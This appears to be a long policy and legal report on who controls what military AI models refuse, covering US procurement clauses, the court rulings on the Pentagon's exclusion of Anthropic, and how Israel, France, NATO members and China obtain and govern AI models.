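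Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also raised concerns about the clause's treatment of open models, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Contractors no longer have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the makers of fully open models, whose training data and code are public as well as their weights. The exemption does not cover open-weight models, which make up most of the models that military contractors retrain.

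In *'Hallelujah'*, Will (2026) found that some earlier critics were relieved by the changes but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency had reduced duplicated work and made the terms more commercially workable, which fairly describes most of the changes.

### Does the clause reach national security systems?

The March draft does not mention or exempt national security systems. It defines "Government" as any organization allowed to buy through the GSA, which includes the Pentagon. If a military office ordered an unclassified chatbot from the GSA's schedule, its contract could therefore include the clause.

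Agencies mostly obtain models for classified networks outside the GSA, through routes such as the Pentagon's own "other transactions" and contractors' platforms. A GSA clause does not apply to those contracts unless they include it. The GSA also based its drafts on M-25-22, a White House budget office memorandum about buying AI that does not cover national security systems. The June directive and Hegseth's memorandum matter far more for a model like Claude Gov.

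The GSA clause could still influence military deals. A vendor that accepts a term for every civilian agency will find it harder to tell the Pentagon that the same term is unworkable. Vendors can likewise cite the GSA's retreat on refusals as a precedent.

### What Congress has enacted

Congress has required reports on military AI and restricted some foreign models, but these laws do not settle whether a vendor may limit lawful use. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. Until the end of 2029, the fiscal 2025 act also requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision lets the committees block a change or a weapon.

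The fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act became law in December 2025, before the dispute with Anthropic became public. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* describes section 1532, which restricts AI that poses a security risk, such as DeepSeek's, in Pentagon contracts. Officials can waive this restriction only for research, national security analysis or mission-critical work. The act's next section covers how the Pentagon assesses and oversees its AI models, which gives model testing a statutory basis that a change of directive cannot remove.

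The House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024. It would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying certain personal data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate never passed it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. If it had become law, an "all lawful uses" clause would have permitted much less of the surveillance that worried Anthropic. When Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, Axios described Congress as stalled on military AI.

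| Instrument | Who decides what a model refuses | Who checks | Who can waive the rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 memorandum and framework | The vendor; the framework limited agencies' uses | Each agency | The agency's chief AI officer, for some precautions but not the bans | Repealed in June 2026 |
| June 2026 directive | The vendor before delivery; later changes need government approval | The Pentagon, the NSA and intelligence agencies | Agency heads can keep an offending vendor for up to a year at a time | In force |
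| GSA clause, March draft | The vendor through training, but not through classifiers or policies | The buying agency, with its own tests | The agency and contractor, by agreement | Replaced |
| GSA clause, final version | The vendor; the agency can suspend the model | The government, with automated tests | The GSA can withdraw the clause | In force since October 19, 2026 |
| Defence authorisation act, fiscal 2026 | Not addressed in the provisions described here | The Pentagon | Officials, for limited uses of restricted foreign AI | Enacted in December 2025 |

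## The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion, March to November 2026

Two federal courts have ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, with opposite results. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco set aside one supply chain risk designation, finding that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The second designation alone keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, but civilian agencies may still use it.

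The September ruling also matters to other vendors because the judges counted the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude as part of the risk to national security.

### Two statutes and two courts

Secretary Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws at once, and the company received notice of both designations on March 4. Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010, out of concern that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The newer law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

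| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system's design, production, operation or upkeep | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product's design, production, operation or upkeep |
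| To what end | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function, use or operation | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the function, use or operation of the product or its data |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
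| Other steps | Consult procurement officials first; tell Congress which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered and why they would not do | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest requires acting at once |
| Where a supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic had to file two cases because Congress requires challenges under § 4713 to go to a single appeals court. It filed both on March 9, Lawfare reported. In California it also challenged President Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's post on X, in which he told military contractors to stop all business with the company. Section 3252 authorises neither. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that Hegseth's statements went far beyond his statutory authority. The government later conceded in court that no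 statute supported the ban on all business with Anthropic.

### The memorandum of March 2

The Pentagon's reasons come almost entirely from one document, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. It is dated March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth publicly announced the exclusion.

Michael argued on technical grounds that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt someone had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors.

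He also wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", which he thought was enough to meet the definition in § 3252. He added that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

In the California case, the government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access a model after delivery, and it stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also noted that Michael had not mentioned the Pentagon's own testing of each new version, explained why that testing would miss hidden biases, or discussed any measure short of exclusion. His complaint about the press gave Anthropic written evidence that its public statements were one of the reasons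 for excluding it.

### The March injunction and the April order

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude and left it free to switch to other vendors by lawful means. The administration then removed the risk label and allowed government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

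She had no authority over the second designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the appeal was pending. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", including what counts as a supply chain risk under § 4713. But with the United States at war with Iran, they gave less weight to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" than to the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

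"Relatively contained" understates the possible financial harm, since Anthropic had given the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. MeriTalk reported that after the April order, the company was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies. Its position is much the same now.

### The August ruling in California

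Lin decided the California case without a trial. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, including its claim that the designation was arbitrary.

On its free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements substantially motivated the government's actions. Lin found direct evidence of this in the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its conduct in the press. The orders also came one day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

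The government then had to show that it would have done the same to a company that refused in private. Its best evidence was Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24, which came before Amodei's statement and, by Anthropic's own account, depended on the contract term. Lin replied that the dispute was already in the news by then, and that nobody at the Pentagon had raised a supply chain risk before the news coverage began. She added that the two restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance.

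She also relied on a government filing that said the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She reasoned that, if so, Anthropic could not have avoided exclusion by accepting the terms. This is her weaker point, since officials might reasonably have been less suspicious of a vendor that had signed.

Governments normally have more freedom to react to a contractor's speech than to a private citizen's, because they are managing their own work. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because barring a company from all federal work and telling other firms to shun it is different from ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won even if the rule had applied.

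Her second main finding was that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a hearing. Officials had damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to be considered for government work. They could do this without warning only in an emergency, and Lin found none, since the Pentagon decides when to start using each new version of Claude. At a hearing, Anthropic could also have corrected the Pentagon's mistaken belief that the company had access to deployed models. Lin relied for the rule on advance notice partly on a case the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier, in which the Pentagon had labelled the company Hesai a "Chinese military company".

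She then wrote that § 3252 is "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or negotiating stubbornly. She also found that Hegseth had failed to follow the required steps. He sent six identical notices to congressional committees without discussing a less intrusive measure in any of them. Ordinary procurement was an obvious option, since Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude that way.

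Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and its claims against a few agencies that had done nothing to carry the order out.

The America First Policy Institute objected that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another vendor, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a weaker justification for orders that also covered the housing finance regulator.

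### The September ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit ruled under the broader statute, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The news site Bot Mutiny's report *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the reasoning on the statute and the dissent.

Katsas held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under § 4713 without any bad motive. He did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his account, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse. It "encodes restrictions into Claude" that stop the model from doing things the company wants to prevent, such as making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He also described how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles. These restrictions had stopped Claude from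 doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion".

This reasoning fits trained refusals much better than it fits the disputed terms. Anthropic's contractual bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare could not stop Claude from answering a request, so it is hard to see how they manipulated its function. The best-documented refusals of government work, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model and were unrelated to either ban. Katsas's argument is stronger as a prediction that a vendor that objects to a use today might train its next model to refuse it.

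The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that no measure short of exclusion would be enough. Katsas wrote that Hegseth had chosen "a clean break" over the delay and expense of a "granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each main contractor.

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had wrongly claimed urgency to avoid giving it advance notice. The majority held that any such error was harmless because an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority's reasoning assumes that Hegseth would have been as hard to persuade in February as he was in June, after he had publicly called his decision final and Anthropic had sued him.

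On free speech, the majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy for AI safety. But it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in § 4713, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

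The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But courts often read a general word at the end of a list as covering the same kind of thing as the other items. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

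The practical consequences favour Henderson. Almost all software denies its users something. On the majority's reading, the maker of a program that locks after five wrong passwords has manipulated the program, because its design denies a function. The law would then restrain an agency head mainly through the two written findings, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. If judges defer on both, as the majority did here, little restraint is left.

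### How the courts treated the same facts

The two rulings do not contradict each other on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. But the courts drew different conclusions from the same facts.

Lin concluded that the main reason for the designation did not hold, because Anthropic cannot reach a deployed model. The D.C. Circuit majority did not need to dispute that fact to answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That is fair, since a military that never upgraded would soon fall behind. But the Pentagon tests each new version and can keep the old one if it dislikes the results, so Anthropic's continuing influence is over what it offers, as any supplier's is.

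Models are also unpredictable. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin concluded that the Pentagon's concern was not really about Anthropic's technology. At the May hearing in Washington, Katsas and Rao suggested that unpredictability, together with distrust of the vendor, might be enough to justify the exclusion. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". Lin's view is more convincing, because the Pentagon replaced Claude with other black boxes, and unpredictability is a reason to test all of them.

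Both courts also considered whether Anthropic might alter a model before delivering it. Lin looked for a risk of secret sabotage and found no reason to expect any. The D.C. Circuit majority read manipulation to include openly training a model to refuse certain requests, so a vendor could be a risk even if it published every refusal it trained into a model.

The rulings differed most sharply over whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Katsas wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The operation was the Maduro raid. In Lin's view, Anthropic had only asked a question about it and had not then tried to stop Claude's use. The appeals court noted Anthropic's suggestion that the episode was a misunderstanding, but pointed out that, according to news reports Anthropic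 itself had submitted, the company had raised concerns with Palantir.

The rulings conflict on free speech, though less than they first appear to. Lin reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's post as well as a formal designation, and most of the angry language is in the posts. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under § 4713. A judge could accept that the posts were retaliation and still think the Pentagon would have dropped Anthropic over the contract term. That distinction is harder to apply to Michael's memo, which both courts had before them and which lists Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons for distrusting the company.

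### What neither court decided

Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may choose another vendor. Lin's rulings allow it to do so, and Anthropic offered to help with the transition. A complete victory would therefore let Anthropic compete for Pentagon work again, but would not restore any of the work it had lost.

No court has ruled on whether a usage policy binds the military. A judge would need a claim that someone had broken the policy to decide that, and neither side made one. Lin described the policy as a contractual limit that the companies delivering Claude had agreed to, which leaves open whether Anthropic could enforce it against the Pentagon itself. The D.C. Circuit mentioned the dispute over the Maduro raid but did not say whether the policy covered the raid.

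The judges also did not decide whether Anthropic was right about the reliability of autonomous weapons or about gaps in surveillance law. They did not consider whether the government could use the Defense Production Act to force a vendor to remove restrictions or retrain a model, or say how many requests a military model may refuse. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the facts of Anthropic's exclusion, which it upheld. The Pentagon would have to make new written findings before excluding OpenAI for blocking a request.

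The majority's reasoning should nevertheless worry OpenAI, which says it runs its own classifiers for the Pentagon and can update them at its discretion. That gives it more power over a working system than Anthropic ever had. If trained refusals can amount to manipulation, a classifier that the vendor can change at any time fits the definition even better.

### What exclusion means for integrators

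Under § 4713 an agency can refuse to buy from an excluded supplier and can also stop its contractors from using that supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work. In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all Pentagon systems and networks within 180 days. The order covers every contract with a defence supplier and required officials to write the ban into current and future ones. An integrator such as Palantir therefore cannot deliver Claude to the Pentagon inside its own product.

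It can still use Claude for unrelated business, because the government has given up defending Hegseth's wider ban.

It is harder to say whether the exclusion covers software that Claude only helped write. Suppose an integrator's engineers used Claude to write part of a logistics program that the Army now runs, but the program contains no model and never contacts Anthropic. It is unclear whether this counts as using Anthropic to perform work for the Pentagon. Trade associations told the California court that their members faced "a compliance crisis with no clear guidance" about products that include work done with Claude. The regulations under § 3252 exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally, but Lin set aside the designation under that statute, and the § 4713 exclusion remains. Since the D.C. Circuit majority excused the Pentagon from examining each contractor's uses individually,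 a contractor can't count on officials to make fine distinctions.

*What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. For a company with large Pentagon contracts and modest use of Claude, that may well be the cheapest option. Some firms had gone further than the law required even before the first injunction. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions.

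Integrators also have to consider their own software. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain about their position. CCIA is a technology trade association that joined a brief on Anthropic's side, but its reading of the majority opinion is sound. "Any person" includes an integrator, and an integrator that writes system instructions telling a model to decline certain requests, or adds a classifier that blocks them, is also shaping a product to deny some uses. The safest course is to get the Pentagon's written agreement to each limit and to build products so that one vendor's model can replace another's.

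### The rehearing petition and the remaining appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three-judge panel or before the full court (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the panel's ruling conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, earlier D.C. Circuit cases and Lin's ruling.

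The court had not acted on the petition by November 20. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and federal appeals courts grant very few such petitions. But a divided panel, a new question of law and a conflicting ruling elsewhere all improve Anthropic's chances.

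Even if the D.C. Circuit agreed to rehear the case, the Pentagon would not immediately reopen to Claude. The court normally cancels a panel's judgment when it grants a rehearing, but the exclusion was in force before that judgment. It would continue unless the court suspended it, which the court declined to do in April.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on April 2. It did not ask for an emergency stay, and the Ninth Circuit paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Coverage of the litigation in October and November does not mention a government appeal against the August judgment. The government usually has 60 days to appeal, which would have ended in late October if counted from the day of the judgment.

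## How militaries outside the United States obtain and control models, 2024 to 2026

The American rulings do not bind foreign governments, which have dealt with vendors' limits in different ways. Israel has relied on commercial clouds, and in September 2025 Microsoft switched off some services for an Israeli intelligence unit. France runs models from the French vendor Mistral on its own servers. NATO, Britain and Germany have ordered air-gapped services from Google. China's armed forces buy systems built on Chinese models.

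A state that runs a model on its own servers is protected from having its access cut off, but this alone does not let it change what the model refuses.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency, was keeping a vast archive of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit began storing calls there in 2022 because its own computers could not hold those of an entire population, according to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*. Officers could replay and analyse the recordings.

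Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military once. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that it had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in clouds run by other companies.

The Guardian's report concerned Microsoft's own cloud, where the company could have seen more but chose not to look at the ministry's files. Smith, Microsoft's president, told staff on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the new inquiry had used only the company's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Billing records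 can show that a customer is storing thousands of terabytes, but not whose voices are in the files. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments.

The ministry was a standard commercial customer of Microsoft, so the company's Acceptable Use Policy and code of conduct for AI services applied. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, those terms require human oversight and prohibit uses that facilitate mass surveillance of civilians. That ban is broader than Anthropic's red line on surveillance, which protects only Americans.

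Microsoft disabled certain subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, and kept its other business with the ministry. It gave Israeli officials a chance to show that their use had complied with the terms. The final report, published in June 2026, did not change the factual findings.

The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft cut off its access. A Guardian extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* dates the move to within days of the August article, about seven weeks before the cut-off. Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* puts the archive at up to 8,000 terabytes. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented.

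Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not harmed operations. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the timing supports their claim about the backup. Microsoft could withdraw its own tools, but it could not control the recordings once they had left its servers, or what another company's software might do with them.

After the inquiry, senior managers were also concerned that some staff in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew of the unit's work, according to *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Several employees who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were reservists. Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to look more closely at how it handles employees' security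 clearances in some countries. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also depends on staff with security clearances, and Microsoft's experience suggests that such staff do not always tell the vendor what it needs to know.

### Israel's contract with Google and Amazon

If the archive did go to Amazon, Amazon may have had no right to do what Microsoft did. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes an investigation by +972 Magazine, describes leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry that include a final version of the contract. According to the documents, the contract bars both companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even when that use breaks the companies' own terms. A company that restricted Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties.

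A finance ministry analysis found that Israel could use any service offered as long as it did not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms resemble the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause, with Israeli law as the limit. The ban on suspending service goes further than the published part of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI says it could end if the government broke the terms.

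The companies have not confirmed this account. Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, and said its acceptable use policy governed the contract. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Google also describes Nimbus as not aimed at military or classified work, and criticises the company for refusing to resolve the contradiction between that description and the reported terms. Amazon said it could not see its customers' workloads. A finance ministry spokesperson would not discuss terms but said that "stringent contractual obligations" bound both companies.

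Officials wrote the Nimbus terms before chatbots were in wide use. The reported clauses concern access to services, and they do not settle whether a model's refusal counts as a restriction on use. If a language model on the Google cloud declined to help an Israeli officer plan a strike, Israel might argue that the refusal restricted its use of the product. Google could answer that it had supplied the same model everyone else gets and had suspended nothing.

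### France and Mistral

France has tried to avoid depending on a foreign vendor. In May 2024 it created AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency, so that the country could master the technology and, as Airbus (2025) puts it, "avoid dependence on other nations". In February 2025 the ministry announced GenIAl.intradef, a set of AI tools that its own staff had built for its internal network (Ministère des Armées, 2025). The tools answer questions, summarise, translate and transcribe, using a chatbot model adapted to the ministry's vocabulary. An officer on the general staff said the armed forces needed an AI made in their own image that respected their values. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 people have used the platform.

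AMIAD signed a memorandum with Mistral in March 2025 and a framework agreement that December. The agreement lasts three years and its value is undisclosed, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. It covers the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office and the navy's hydrographic service (The Star, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, 2026). Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure", in a statement quoted by Marchandon for Reuters. The company also said it would fine-tune models for the work.

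*« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that the ministry's uses for Mistral's models include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, an experimental unit of combat robots. Pendragon, at least, could raise the same question about autonomous weapons that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business." He argued that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a supplier to make those choices. Emil Michael made a similar argument to Anthropic. Mensch said Mistral would still choose whom to work with. The company also has contracts with the armed forces of Singapore and Luxembourg, and defence brings in 10 to 15% of its revenue.

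Mensch's statement is the clearest public one by any vendor outside the United States about who sets usage limits, but he made it in an interview, and the text of the French agreement is not public. He also said that Mistral adds guardrails so that a model "behaves the way you've told it to", which suggests that customers decide what those guardrails block.

A vendor that has no objection to military work can still ship a model that refuses military requests. EdgeRunner Medium, which is based on an open Mistral model, refused many of the US Army veterans' questions. If a French planner ran into similar refusals, the ministry could ask Mistral to retrain the model. AMIAD could also retrain Mistral's open-weight models itself.

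The Ministère des Armées' *Sécurisation de l'intelligence artificielle* praises a tool from the French firm PRISM Eval that tries to get language models to produce dangerous material, leak information or bypass their guardrails. Such tests find requests that a model should have refused, so a tester looking for unwanted refusals would need different questions.

In June 2026 France designated defence AI an essential security interest, which lets the armed forces ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures allowed by EU law. According to Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l'intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), some purchases could take weeks instead of months. The ministry also wants to "control the dependencies" it accepts, a more modest aim than eliminating them. Its formal definition of defence AI covers AI in systems that enable the use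 or suppression of force, so an assistant that drafts contracts may fall outside it.

The procurement agency has begun rewriting its contract clauses to require open systems that can incorporate AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026). If the new clauses work, the ministry could replace a model that refuses too much without replacing the system around it. Airbus already has a contract worth up to €50 million to fit AI components into French weapons and information systems.

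### Air-gapped Google services for NATO, Britain and Germany

Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, which runs on servers in the customer's own building. BWI, the company that runs the German armed forces' computing, announced in May 2025 that it had chosen this version for its own data centres. Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract that September, and NATO's communications agency announced a deal in November for an alliance training and analysis centre in Poland.

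Google also offers its Gemini models on this equipment. In public, the customers and Google have mostly discussed where the data stays and who can access it. None of the three announcements covers who decides what a model will refuse or whether the customer may retrain it.

Google could not disable a running service for these customers the way Microsoft did for Unit 8200, because it has no connection to the service. It could stop supplying new versions and support, but that would take longer to affect them. It would also have no billing record of individual requests, so it would lack even the limited evidence that Microsoft used.

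Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety filters when the US government asks. No similar agreement with a European ministry has been published, though one may exist. If the filters run on the customer's servers, the customer's engineers might be able to change them without Google's help, depending on how Google packaged them and what the contract allows.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

European law does little to fill the gap. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether an army, an intelligence agency or a private contractor does the work. This is slightly narrower than the complete exclusion of defence that Constantin (2026) describes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

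The word "exclusively" matters when a system has both military and civilian uses. If an army lent the police a system for analysing faces in crowds, the Act would apply to its use in ordinary law enforcement. Mistral also has to follow the Act's rules for general-purpose models when it sells civilian customers the same model it supplies to the army. Those rules might affect the army's version, though the Act does not list questions that a model must answer or refuse.

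National law, international law and the contract limit purely military systems. The EU's treaties leave responsibility for national security to member states, which disagree about how to use it. The law firm CMS notes that Austria and the European Parliament want strict limits on lethal weapons that operate without meaningful human control, while France is developing combat robots. CMS adds that after a wrongful strike, investigators would have to examine design, testing, procurement, supervision and use to determine who was responsible.

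The exclusion therefore leaves a European ministry in much the same position as the Pentagon. The ministry can accept a vendor's usage policy, negotiate its removal, or choose a vendor like Mistral that does not claim a say in how its models are used. The public has less information about deployments in Europe, where no lawsuit has forced a ministry or vendor to describe one under oath.

### How China's military buys domestic models

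Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama by 2024, but recent tenders point to domestic models. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes some of its purchasing notices, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes were among the leading winners, but many contracts went to younger private companies and universities. The awards covered all kinds of AI, not just language models.

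Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen about a dozen PLA tenders from that year naming DeepSeek's models and only one naming Alibaba's Qwen. A US official had earlier told Reuters that procurement records for the PLA and related defence firms mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. The official's count covers more organisations, and one purchase can produce several mentions. A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not whether the supplier delivered a working system or whether soldiers use it.

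Such a sale can happen without DeepSeek's involvement, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The US official accused DeepSeek of willingly helping the Chinese military, but the tenders alone do not prove that, just as EdgeRunner's products do not prove that OpenAI helped build them.

When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, the licence for the weights ruled out military use "in any way". A month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such restriction, and it has used that licence for later models. There is no sign that the earlier ban stopped anyone in China. A Chinese company would find it hard to enforce such a ban against China's army, and a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

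China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules do not cover a model on a closed military network, but such a model may still have the refusals its developer trained into it to comply with them. An intelligence officer who asks about unrest in a Chinese province could then receive the evasive answer meant for the public. The PLA or its contractor could remove that behaviour by retraining the model, as EdgeRunner did with an American one.

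DeepSeek R1 was among the models most willing to answer the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's test, which suggests that the PLA would have fewer refusals to remove. But the veterans wrote in English about American military work, and the model might behave differently on questions in Chinese about Taiwan.

Little is known about the limits on how China's military may use AI models. In a 2021 position paper, China told the United Nations that weapons using AI should stay under human control, but the paper does not bind suppliers. Neither the tenders nor the studies of them show any contract terms that let a vendor refuse a military use.

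### Control over hardware and control over refusals

| Arrangement | Who runs the servers | Can the vendor cut it off? | Who can retrain the model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200 on Azure | Microsoft | Yes, and it did in part | The vendor | Microsoft's statements and press reports |
| Israel's Nimbus contract | Google and Amazon | The contract reportedly forbids it | The vendor, for closed models | Leaked documents |
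| Mistral in France | The French state | Probably not once it is installed | Mistral; also the state, for open-weight models | Ministry and company statements; the rest is inference |
| Google's air-gapped cloud | The customer | Not remotely | Google, unless the contract says otherwise | Announcements; the rest is inference |
| DeepSeek in China | The PLA or a contractor | No | The PLA or a contractor | Tenders and press reports |

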